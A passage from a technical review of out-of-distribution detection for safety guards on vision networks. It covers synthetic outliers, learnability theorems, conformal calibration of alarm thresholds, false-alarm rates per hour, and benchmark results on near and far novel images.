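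The result depends on which names are in the list. De la Jara and colleagues found that NegLabel's selection procedure picks almost the same words whatever the known classes are, and that those words helped on ImageNet but hurt on handwritten digits. A list of object names also does little to detect covariate shift. An engineer could add entries such as "runway in heavy rain", but only for conditions they have thought of.

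### Outliers made near the boundary

Scraped images are mostly easy to tell from familiar ones, so some methods generate harder outliers. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* used a generative adversarial network (an image generator trained against a second network that learns to detect its fakes) to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran the paper's code with default settings on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose only from 0.881 to 0.896, whereas fine-tuning the same network on real outliers raised it to 0.972. The original paper had tuned the method for each test set, which a guard's designer cannot do.

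Image generators have since become much better. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe SynOOD, which uses them to adapt CLIP:

1. A language model that accepts images lists what a familiar picture contains besides its main subject. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, a tourist, a leaf and a railing.
2. A diffusion model repaints the picture using that list as its prompt, but keeps much of the original, so the scene stays similar while the panda gives way to its surroundings.
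3. An ordinary classifier computes the energy score of the result. The method uses the score's gradient to adjust the diffusion model's starting noise and repaints the picture, three times in all, aiming for images near the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar.
4. CLIP matches each synthetic image with one of NegLabel's outside names. The method then trains a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder to strengthen these matches, and separately adjusts the vectors of about half the outside names.

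On the standard ImageNet benchmark, the paper reports that SynOOD improved AUROC by 2.80% and reduced FPR95 by 11.13% compared with existing methods. It takes under 2 milliseconds per image in use because the synthetic images are generated beforehand. But the classifier in step 3 determines where the boundary is, so if its energy score is badly wrong about some kind of input, the synthetic images will probably miss that kind too. The procedure replaces objects, so it produces semantic novelties but not new weather conditions.

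The table lists what each method takes from outside the familiar data.

| Method | Outside knowledge | When the method uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, softmax or energy | Collected images | Training |
| Extra class | Collected images, labelled "none of these" | Training |
| Adversarially generated outliers | None, if tuned without outside images | Training |
| MCM | CLIP's training on images and text | Operation |
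| NegLabel | CLIP's training and names from WordNet | Operation |
| SynOOD | The same, plus a language model and an image generator | Training and operation |

### When detection can be learned

None of these methods guarantees that it will recognise the next novelty. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending a conference paper from 2022, ask when any method could. In their setting, a learner sees n labelled familiar examples and no outside ones. In operation, an unknown share α of inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution. The risk of a detection rule h is

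R_α(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h)

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm approaches the best available rule as n grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

If every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is permitted, detection is not learnable, because the two may overlap. Suppose familiar values are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and unfamiliar ones between 1 and 3, so that values from 1 to 2 occur in both. If α = 0.1, accepting that region adds 0.05 to the risk and rejecting it adds 0.45. If α = 0.9, these amounts are reversed. The training data are identical in both cases, so the learner cannot know whether to accept or reject the region.

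Fang and colleagues prove that, even when known and unknown inputs do not overlap, detection remains unlearnable for families of rules that have a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many ways the rules can divide up a set of points), can reject any given input, and can accept arbitrarily many inputs. Ordinary neural networks generally meet these conditions when the set of possible inputs is infinite.

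Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that allowing every possible rule does not help either. For example, if a rule must accept every number from 0 to 1 except one, no finite sample of the accepted numbers reveals which one to reject. They also prove that when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are only assumed not to overlap, no learner can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α). If one input in ten is unfamiliar, that bound is 0.09, while accepting every input gives a risk of 0.10.

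Detection becomes learnable under stronger conditions:

| Condition | Result | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, finitely many possible inputs, and a sufficiently rich family of rules | Learnable | Fang and colleagues |
| Finitely many familiar distributions, bounded inputs, and for each familiar distribution one rule that is nearly the best both on it and on every unfamiliar distribution it may meet | Learnable, and not without such a rule | Fang and colleagues |
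| A known minimum distance τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable, but with no fixed limit on the examples needed | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| The same, with a known limit on how widely familiar inputs spread | Learnable with a fixed limit | Garov and Chaudhuri |

Digital images meet the finiteness condition in principle, but this offers little practical help because there are about 10^308 possible grey images of even 8 × 16 pixels with 256 levels. The distance condition leads to the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1, which accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This detector rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows. It never accepts an unfamiliar input if τ is correct, but nobody knows the correct τ for a camera on a vehicle.

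These theorems show that familiar data alone cannot determine where unfamiliar inputs lie, so a detector has to get that information from an assumption or from outside examples. They don't directly cover how to choose outliers, because they assume training without any, and Garov and Chaudhuri explicitly exclude outlier exposure.

One precaution is to remove from the outlier set anything the network ought to handle. Including a scraped photograph of a wet runway trains the network to report low confidence in rain, and creates the kind of overlap between outliers and normal data that makes the best rule depend on α. Another precaution is to collect outliers for the novelties that the safety analysis lists, such as animals and vehicles on the runway. These should include examples that look close to normal operation. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody should expect one detection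 algorithm to work everywhere.

Engineers should also withhold whole categories of outside images from training, not just individual images. If a network trained against trucks and birds also flags deer, that is some evidence that it has learned more than the outliers it saw. The extra-class experiment suggests this evidence is limited, because training on cups helped with cans but not with hamsters.

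## Setting the alarm threshold

A novelty score can act as a guard only after someone sets the value above which the vehicle switches to its fallback. People usually choose such thresholds by hand, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026). Conformal calibration instead uses held-out scores to set a threshold that provably bounds an error rate.

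Familiar images can bound a guard's false-alarm rate, but bounding its false-acceptance rate requires recorded failures. Suppose a guard ignores the camera, picks its novelty score uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm above 0.95. Its false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, but it also accepts 95% of novel images. A guard with a perfect score could have the same false-alarm rate and accept no novel images, so no number of familiar images could distinguish the two.

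### A bound on false alarms

The engineer sets aside n images that played no part in training and on which the perception error stayed within the proof's bound. For a new image x with novelty score s(x), the conformal p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

The five clear-morning images in the earlier ten-image example scored 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.45. If they are the held-out set, a new image that scores 0.30 has a p-value of 2/6, because one held-out score is higher. An image that scores 0.90 has a p-value of 1/6.

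The guard raises an alarm when p(x) is at most a chosen level α. The proof that this limits false alarms to α is short:

1. Suppose that the new image is acceptable and exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 images is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to be the highest of the n + 1, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest.
2. If its score is the r-th highest, its p-value is r/(n + 1).
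3. The guard therefore raises an alarm only if r ≤ α(n + 1). Of the n + 1 equally likely ranks, ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ meet this condition, so the probability of a false alarm is ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), which is at most α.

Tied scores can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds when scores tie. The proof doesn't depend on the score or the network. However, with n held-out images, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so at α = 5% the guard can never raise an alarm with fewer than 19 held-out images.

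Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the bound holds only on average over all the held-out sets an engineer might have collected, and an engineer has just one. The false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. With a target of 10% and 100 held-out images, there is an appreciable chance that the true rate exceeds 15%. With 1,600 images, a rate above 12% is very unlikely. Low targets need far more data, because at 1% even 1,600 images leave a real chance of a rate above 1.5%.

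In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) calibrated the same detector on 53 separate sets of 10,000 photographs of house numbers. The false-alarm rates varied around the 10% target much as the Beta distribution predicts.

An engineer who wants a guarantee for a particular held-out set can use the larger p-values that Bates and colleagues construct, which are valid for at least 90% of such sets. With 1,000 held-out images, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible value, 0.001, to 0.0046. The larger p-values make the guard miss more outliers.

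### False alarms per hour

The FPR95 threshold used in benchmarks accepts 95% of familiar images, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of α = 5%. At that threshold, a guard that makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If the false alarms were independent, a taxiing aircraft would get its first after two seconds on average. In real video they come in bursts, for instance while a shadow lies across the runway, so the interruptions would be fewer and longer, but the aircraft would still be impossible to operate.

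One false alarm in ten hours means one in 360,000 decisions, or about 3 in a million. A p-value that low requires about 360,000 held-out scores, and the guard then raises an alarm only when an image scores higher than all of them. The false alarm rate would still vary with the held-out set. By the Beta distribution, about one set in ten would lead to a rate more than 2.3 times the target, or a false alarm at least every 4.3 hours on average.

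Ten hours of video contain 360,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, and the ten hours may cover only a few runs in similar weather. The frames are therefore not exchangeable with a frame from next month's run. Researchers calibrating on driving data have obtained exchangeable samples by picking one at random from each recorded scene. Getting 360,000 samples that way here would take 360,000 runs. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites a proof that conformal calibration still works for many dependent sequences, but with a weaker bound.

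Engineers can also reduce the number of decisions. A guard that decides once a second needs only 36,000 held-out scores for the same target, but at 5 m/s the aircraft may travel 5 m before the guard detects a problem. Requiring several frames to agree also suppresses isolated false alarms, but not those that come in bursts.

### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often novel frames occur. If a fraction π of frames is novel, and the guard flags a share d of novel frames and a share a of familiar ones, then

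share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is novel and the score has an FPR95 of 60%, so the guard catches 40% of novel frames. In 10,000 frames, it raises about 500 false alarms and an average of 0.4 real ones, so about one alarm in 1,250 is real. The table extends the calculation to lower false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Real alarms, if the guard catches 40% of novel frames | Real alarms, if it catches all of them |
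|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 0.004% | 1.4 | 50% | 71% |

Even a perfect score would produce 500 false alarms for each real one at the benchmark threshold, so the false-alarm rate has to fall before a better score can help much. The lower rows of the third column are optimistic, because raising the threshold to cut false alarms also makes the guard miss more novel frames.

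Bates and colleagues study the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false share directly. It sorts the p-values of m inputs in increasing order, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most rα/m, and flags the inputs with the r smallest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the flagged inputs are familiar. They prove that this still holds for conformal p-values, which are not independent because they all depend on the same held-out set. The same dependence raises the false alarm rate of Fisher's test, an older method that combines many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outlier. When the batch is three times the size of the held-out set, Fisher's test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

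In tests on credit card fraud with a target of 20%, an average of 19.1% of the transactions the procedure flagged were legitimate, and it found 68% of the frauds. But a tenth of the transactions in these tests were fraudulent, and rarer anomalies require more held-out scores. To flag a single novel frame among 10,000 with a target of 10%, the procedure needs a p-value of 0.00001 and therefore about 100,000 held-out scores. It also needs the whole batch before it can decide, so it suits a search through recorded journeys better than a guard that must act on the current frame.

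### Calibrating on recorded failures

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao et al., 2021) bounds false acceptances by applying the same reasoning to recorded failures. For a perception guard, a failure is an image on which the network's error exceeded the proof's bound. Given M failures and a target miss rate ε, the engineer sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of their novelty scores, where k = ⌊ε(M + 1)⌋, and flags every image that scores at or above it. A new failure comparable to the recorded ones is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 ranks. The guard misses it only if it ranks among the k lowest, which happens with probability at most k/(M + 1) ≤ ε.

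With 19 failures and a target of 5%, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score that any recorded failure received. A new failure is equally likely to take any of 20 ranks, and the guard misses it only if it ranks lowest. Luo and colleagues' algorithm has a slightly looser bound that formally requires more than 19 failures, and they recommend about 30 in practice. In the ten-image example, the five rain images are the failures. The lowest of them scored 0.30, so the guard flags every image that scores 0.30 or more. Its miss rate is at most 1/6, and it stops the aircraft needlessly for the clear image that scored 0.45.

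This bound is also an average. If the failures are independent, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^19, or 38%, and the probability that it exceeds 10% is 14%. An engineer needs 59 failures to be 95% sure that this rule keeps the miss rate below 5%. That is still far fewer than the 40,000 images used to train the taxiing network.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a system that warns drivers when another vehicle is about to come too close. With only 50 to 70 dangerous situations for calibration, the miss rate stayed within one or two percentage points of the target, and the false alarm rate was well below 1% on one of the two driving datasets. On a robot that picks up objects, with a target miss rate of 5%, the method missed 5% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 11%.

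They then replaced the robot's score with random noise. The miss rate still met the target, but the system raised an alarm in 90 to 95% of the safe cases. A proven miss rate therefore doesn't show that the score is informative, and engineers also have to look at the false alarms. Having too few failures can also cause many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that, with M failures and a target miss rate of ε, a warning rule based only on the ranking of the scores must flag at least 1 − (M + 1)ε of the safe cases, which is 45% for ten failures and a 5% target.

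*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) measured the trade-off of setting lower targets, using two public networks that find fire and smoke in photographs. The study calibrated an alarm on the photographs that contained fire or smoke. At the same confidence threshold of 0.5, one network missed 17.3% of these images and the other missed 8.4%. After calibration, both networks met every target on average over 200 random splits of the data.

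| Miss target | False alarms, YOLOv8n | False alarms, YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 6.9% |

False alarms rise steeply at the 1% target because a few images, such as one of a tiny fire on the horizon, received a score of zero. Catching even some of the weakest images requires a threshold low enough to flag many harmless ones. The same would happen to a novelty guard whose recorded failures include errors on ordinary-looking images. If one of 19 failures looks more familiar than half of the acceptable images, the guard must flag at least half of the acceptable images to meet a 5% target.

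### Which failures are comparable

"Comparable" again means exchangeable. Nineteen failures in rain bound the miss rate in similar rain but not in snow. Nineteen frames from one shower are closer to one independent failure than to 19. Simulated failures may score differently from those on a real runway. Failures found only because an older guard flagged them tend to have high scores, so a threshold set on them will be too high for the failures nobody noticed.

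Retraining also invalidates the set. If engineers add the 19 images to the training data, the new network may handle them correctly, and the score may change. The engineers then need to collect new images that the new network gets wrong.

The mix of failure types also matters. In Sandireddy's tests with a 5% target, one network detected 99.6% of the images with both fire and smoke but only 91.8% of those with smoke alone. A guard calibrated on 90 rain failures and 10 shadow failures could meet a 10% target while accepting every shadow failure. Luo and colleagues show that the ratio of failures to safe cases does not affect the bound, so engineers can seek out failures without weakening it.

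Sinha and colleagues extend the guarantee from single decisions to whole runs of the aircraft, and they also calibrate on examples of the conditions they expect. These examples would come from a few trial runs before deployment, for instance when an aircraft trained on American runways is about to operate in Europe. This is realistic, because collecting a few dozen failures in a known new condition takes much less work than retraining the network, and the strength of the guarantee does not depend on the network's size. But the method cannot cover conditions that nobody anticipated, and catching those was a main reason for adding a guard.

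Calibrating on normal data alone is common in robotics and requires no examples of failure. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets its threshold from normal episodes and calls the resulting error level approximate. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on successful runs and notes that the false-alarm guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with them. Exchangeability is not guaranteed in its tests on unseen tasks, so a change of task can invalidate even the false-alarm bound.

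Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured how often calibrated alarm thresholds meet their error targets on familiar and unseen tasks. They monitored robots controlled by a single network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. On familiar tasks, both the false-alarm and the missed-failure targets held in every run where their method could certify a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86% of those runs. This is a large improvement on the 0 to 21% achieved by earlier methods, but a guarantee that fails in at least one run in seven after a change of task is weak support for a safety proof.

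### Who pays for each error

If an engineer has both kinds of data, the acceptable images give a lower limit on the threshold, below which there are too many false alarms, and the failures give an upper limit, above which there are too many misses. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no threshold meets both targets, and the engineer must find a better score, change the proof's error bound, or give up one of the targets. This happens in the ten-image example when both targets are 1/6, because the clear images require a threshold of at least 0.45 and the rain images require one of at most 0.30.

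Luo and colleagues would give up the false-alarm target, because an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience while a missed one can be catastrophic. That is reasonable for a dashboard warning light, but false alarms are more serious when the guard triggers braking. A car that stops needlessly on a motorway can cause a collision, and an aircraft that stops on a runway blocks the next aircraft. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that stops for every object it senses because it cannot tell pedestrians from vehicles. They consider this too conservative because the car would be much less available for use.

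Lowering the fire detector YOLOv8n's miss target from 5% to 1% raises its false alarm rate by about 7 percentage points and catches about 4 more of every 100 fire images. If one image in 10,000 contains fire, that is nearly 18,000 extra false alarms for each extra fire image caught. The stricter target is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 18,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true when lives are at stake and a false alarm wastes seconds, but probably not when each false alarm sends out a fire crew.

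False alarms burden the operator from the first day, while false acceptances endanger passengers and bystanders and may not occur in months of testing. At a 5% false alarm rate, a hundred hours of trials would produce 180,000 false alarms and perhaps no dangerous novel input. The designers would have ample evidence that the threshold was too strict and none that it was too loose, so they would probably raise it until alarms became rare. This is an inference from the arithmetic and the incentives, not a finding about vehicles in service. After such a change, the published FPR95 would no longer describe the guard, because a score that accepts 60% of novel images at the benchmark threshold accepts at least as many at a higher one.

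The maker of a large fleet also has more reason to worry about misses than a single driver does. Luo and colleagues observe that most drivers will face at most one collision, so a 5% chance that the warning fails describes their risk well. Across a fleet, failures can be correlated, so many guards may miss the same unusual condition on the same day. Luo and colleagues found little sign of this in their driving data, where the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014 over repeated splits at a target of 6%. But that variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target, and the splits all came from the same pool of recordings. A snowstorm in a city where the vehicles' models were trained only on clear weather would be a much harder test.

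## Testing on new inputs that resemble the training data

Calibration sets a threshold that controls how often the guard errs on images like those in its calibration set. The score determines how many novel images the guard catches at that threshold. Many benchmarks test scores on images that look nothing like the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. A vehicle will also meet novel images that resemble its training data, which for the taxiing aircraft could show light drizzle, dusk, or a neighbouring runway with different markings. Most published tests on novel images of this kind use photographs of new classes, so they are only indirect evidence of how a guard would perform in such conditions.

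### How researchers build the test sets

The most direct method is to hold out some classes of a data set during training, so that all the images come from one source. Each split requires training a new network, so researchers more often keep one network and take the novel classes from a second data set. For example, they test a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100, which has different classes but similar images.

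OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark suite, uses the second method for ImageNet and sorts its test sets into near and far groups. Several sets draw on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes.

| Test set | Group | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | Classes from ImageNet-21K that are close in meaning to the known ones |
| NINCO | Near | Images that people inspected one by one to remove known classes |
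| ImageNet-OOD | Near, outside OpenOOD's usual list | Images from ImageNet-21K, also inspected by hand |
| iNaturalist | Far | Photographs of wild species |
| Textures | Far | Patterns such as stripes |
| OpenImage-O | Far | A selection from a large general photo collection |

Hand inspection matters because test sets that seem novel often contain familiar objects. According to Balachandran's *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), the group behind NINCO found that more than half of the images in some widely used sets showed objects from known classes. The benchmark counts a false acceptance when a detector correctly accepts such an image.

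Test sets meant to contain only known classes can include images of unknown ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier review had failed to assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image separately, using evidence such as a reverse image search and the most similar known classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a fish) that ImageNet labelled an electric ray. Another 962 belonged to a known class, and the annotators could not decide about the remaining 980.

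Benchmarks treat all 50,000 ImageNet validation images as familiar, and the 655 images make up 1.3% of them. If a detector flagged all 655, they would account for about a quarter of the 5% of familiar images that FPR95 allows it to flag wrongly. The group turned them into a new near-distribution test set, which is harder than the others because human checkers had once accepted every image in it as a member of a known class.

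None of these sets contains a familiar scene in bad weather. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses a variant called the full-spectrum test, which also counts known classes with a changed appearance, including corrupted images, as familiar, so a detector that flags them raises a false alarm. This variant suits a guard better than the standard test, provided that the network still answers correctly on the altered images.

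### Near and far scores side by side

*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) gives recent results for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet. The near columns show averages over SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far columns show averages over the three far sets. The last row adds PLUS, a signal proposed in the paper to supplement existing scores.

| Score | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
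|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.760 | 0.852 | 65.6% | 51.5% |
| Maximum logit | 0.765 | 0.896 | 67.8% | 38.2% |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 68.6% | 38.4% |
| Energy with PLUS | 0.807 | 0.930 | 63.6% | 29.0% |

Maximum logit and energy accept about 13 percentage points fewer far images than the softmax baseline but slightly more near ones. Their advantage on the usual benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well they detect near-distribution novelty. The near average also combines two different rates for energy, which accepts 60.6% of NINCO images and 76.5% of SSB-hard images.

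Other scores vary widely even on the far sets. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports a far FPR95 of 34.3% for OpenMax, 44.0% for ODIN, 62.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 40.9% for relative Mahalanobis distance, also on ResNet-50.

A usable guard needs a much lower false-alarm rate than 5%, and at lower rates it catches even fewer near novelties. If the scores of familiar and novel images follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.76 puts the average novel score one standard deviation above the average familiar score. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the guard then catches about 2% of near novelties. With the far AUROC of 0.895, it catches about 9% of far novelties. Real scores don't follow these curves exactly, but a small difference in averages generally leaves few novel images above a strict threshold.

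### Features the network never learned

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the weak results on inputs that resemble the training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) to 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have them too, so training did not reward features that separate cats from dogs.

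The taxiing network could fail in the same way if the aircraft turns onto a taxiway whose edge line looks like the runway's centre line. If the network has learned only to locate a painted line, it could measure the offset from the wrong line while producing ordinary features and therefore an ordinary novelty score.

Li and colleagues built an oracle to find out how often detection fails because of the features themselves. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on labelled features of both familiar and OOD images, then tested on other images from the same two sources. No guard has such labels in advance, so the oracle estimates the best that a feature score could do. Li and colleagues attribute its remaining error, measured as 1 − AUROC, to indistinguishable features.

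A second part of the error comes from uninformative directions in feature space. It equals how much the Mahalanobis score's performance improves when OOD data are used to choose the directions. In an invented example, the ordinary score has an AUROC of 0.75, the score with the best directions has 0.86, and the oracle has 0.93, so this part of the error is 0.11.

| Source of error | Calculation | Size |
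|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable features | 1 − 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Uninformative directions | 0.86 − 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Other | 0.93 − 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1 − 0.75 | 0.25 |

The group applied this to four ImageNet classifiers. On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate familiar images from novel ones. For the two vision transformers, uninformative directions explained nearly all of the remaining error.

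### How good a bound the oracle gives

The oracle used by Li and colleagues can only draw a flat boundary through feature space. A curved boundary might separate more images, so they go a little too far in calling the oracle's error irreducible. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, provide some evidence that a curved boundary makes little difference. They trained similar classifiers on the features of 11 ImageNet networks, using half of each OOD dataset for training and the other half for testing. A linear classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.989, and a neural network with two hidden layers reached 0.991.

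The same experiments suggest that the oracle is too optimistic in another respect. When Lee and Kang tested the linear classifier on an OOD dataset after training it on the others, its AUROC fell to 0.917. A score that used no OOD data reached 0.891. Most of the classifier's earlier advantage over that score therefore came from learning to recognise one particular dataset. An oracle trained and tested on the same dataset has this advantage too, so a guard facing a new source would probably make more errors than the oracle.

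A signal can be easy to detect with labels and hard to detect without them. Suppose that familiar images have 100 independent features with variance 1, and that a novel class shifts one of them by three standard deviations. A classifier that uses only the shifted feature has an AUROC of 0.98. Mahalanobis distance, which sums over all 100 features, reaches only about 0.67. Balachandran proves more generally that, for normally distributed features with a shared covariance matrix, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score depends on the size of the shift relative to the normal spread, not on its direction.

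### Confident answers to unfamiliar images

Scores computed from logits have the same overlap, because the logits are a function of the features. Li and colleagues also object that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits best, and a novel image can fit one of them very well. A network they trained to tell cars from trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, confidence on pictures of striped textures was indistinguishable from confidence on familiar images.

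The reverse also happens. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the network is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared only these familiar images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

Across 14 networks tested on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, the softmax baseline accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images (FPR95). Maximum logit, energy and the entropy of the class probabilities also averaged over 60%. These averages combine datasets that are near to and far from the training data, so resemblance to the training data is only part of the cause of these high error rates.

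The averages also depend on the choice of images and networks. Li and colleagues report that the softmax baseline on ResNet-50 accepts 70.3% of iNaturalist images, while *Don't Replace, Complement* reports 43.3% for a method, network and dataset with the same names. The two papers probably used different iNaturalist images or differently trained versions of ResNet-50. An FPR95 from one paper is therefore a poor basis for judging a score from another.

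Some engineers measure uncertainty by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. Bayesian methods similarly keep a range of plausible parameter values instead of one set. Li and colleagues object that this range narrows as familiar data accumulate, so disagreement shrinks even though novel objects are as common as before. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, a Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting novelty as the training set grew, and its performance approached that of a single network. The experiment was small, and an ensemble may still help when training data are scarce.

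### How far the argument reaches

Li and colleagues' title, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, is broader than their evidence supports. Each of their claims applies to a different group of detectors.

| Claim | Detectors it covers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A novel class can have the same features as a known one | Every score computed from that network's features or logits | Follows logically; measured on image classifiers |
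| Familiar data do not reveal which directions matter | Every detector fitted only to familiar data | Experiments, and proofs under stated assumptions |
| Uncertainty about labels differs from novelty | Scores computed from a classifier's logits | Experiments on images and text |
| A better density model can be a worse detector | Likelihood models | A constructed example and tests on a few models |

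The first claim does not apply to a separate network that processes the camera image, because its features may retain the difference that the perception network discarded. The second claim still applies if engineers fit that network only to familiar data. Neither claim applies to a guard that compares the camera with satellite positioning, or to one that checks whether the estimated offset changes faster than an aircraft can move. Li and colleagues did not test such guards.

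The word "wrong" also applies only if the guard is meant to detect new classes. If it is meant to detect the network's errors, a classifier's low confidence on an ambiguous image of a familiar class is useful. Overlapping features harm both purposes, because if the network gives a dog the same features as a cat, the dog is labeled "cat" and gets a low novelty score.

### Larger networks and outside knowledge

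One reply is that larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, including some that happen to separate the unknown classes. Li and colleagues agree that this reduces the error. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit wrongly accepted 80.4% of the images with ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on an internet-scale set of unlabeled images. On Textures, it accepted 54.4% and 34.4%.

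They also found that the features needed to detect near novelty appear extremely slowly as networks grow. With the largest DINOv2, the oracle still ranked more than 5% of pairs of familiar and novel images the wrong way round on ImageNet-OOD, which is an AUROC below 0.95. With the normal curves used above, an AUROC of 0.95 means accepting about a quarter of the novel images at the FPR95 threshold. The best practical score did worse than the oracle at every network size.

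Part of the apparent gain from pre-training comes from the choice of test images. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and saw a jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21K images, so these networks had probably already trained on the "unknown" classes. That would help if the vehicle later encountered those classes, but the result doesn't measure how well the networks detect other unknown classes.

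More recently, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight supervised networks with 21 scores on a new test set and reported the best score for each network. ResNet-50 accepted 80.2% of the novel images. The best of the eight, a linear classifier on top of the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, accepted 64.4%. No combination of classifier and score in the study accepted fewer than 51%.

Larger networks do much better on the older sets. With EVA02-L, a large pre-trained network, the best FPR95 on the new set was 3.8 times the best on NINCO. No supervised network exceeded an FPR95 of 80.2% on the new set, so EVA02-L at its best accepted at most about 21% of NINCO, whereas the logit scores on ResNet-50 accept more than half. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the group chose the best score after seeing the results on each set.

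Another approach is to give the detector information about things outside the known classes, as NegLabel does with a list of outside names. The detector then checks whether the image resembles one of those things more closely than the known classes, rather than whether it is unusual for the training data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector of this kind built on CLIP. The CLIP row without outside names comes from De la Jara and colleagues, and all figures are FPR95.

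| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax baseline | 74.5% | 56.8% | 60.9% |
| CLIP with known names only (MCM) | 88.7% | 79.9% | 59.5% |
| CLIP with outside names | 70.0% | 60.9% | 18.2% |

Outside names cut the share of accepted textures by more than two-thirds. They also helped on the near sets, but only brought CLIP to about the level of the softmax baseline on ResNet-50. It is easier to separate a striped pattern from every known object by name than to separate two similar species. Asking a different question therefore removes the logical obstacle, but new inputs that resemble the known classes remain hard to detect.

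### Rankings that change with the domain

In an audit from July 2026, De la Jara and colleagues tested whether benchmark rankings, which an engineer might use to choose a detector, hold for other kinds of familiar images. They ran seven CLIP-based detectors on 17 data sets, including photographs of birds, satellite images and drawings. The table gives FPR95 for four detectors on some of these data sets. The last two rows cover only 16 data sets, because the OOD images for the other one included textures from that same data set.

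| Familiar images | MCM | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| Birds | 23% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 98% | 61% | 0% | 38% |
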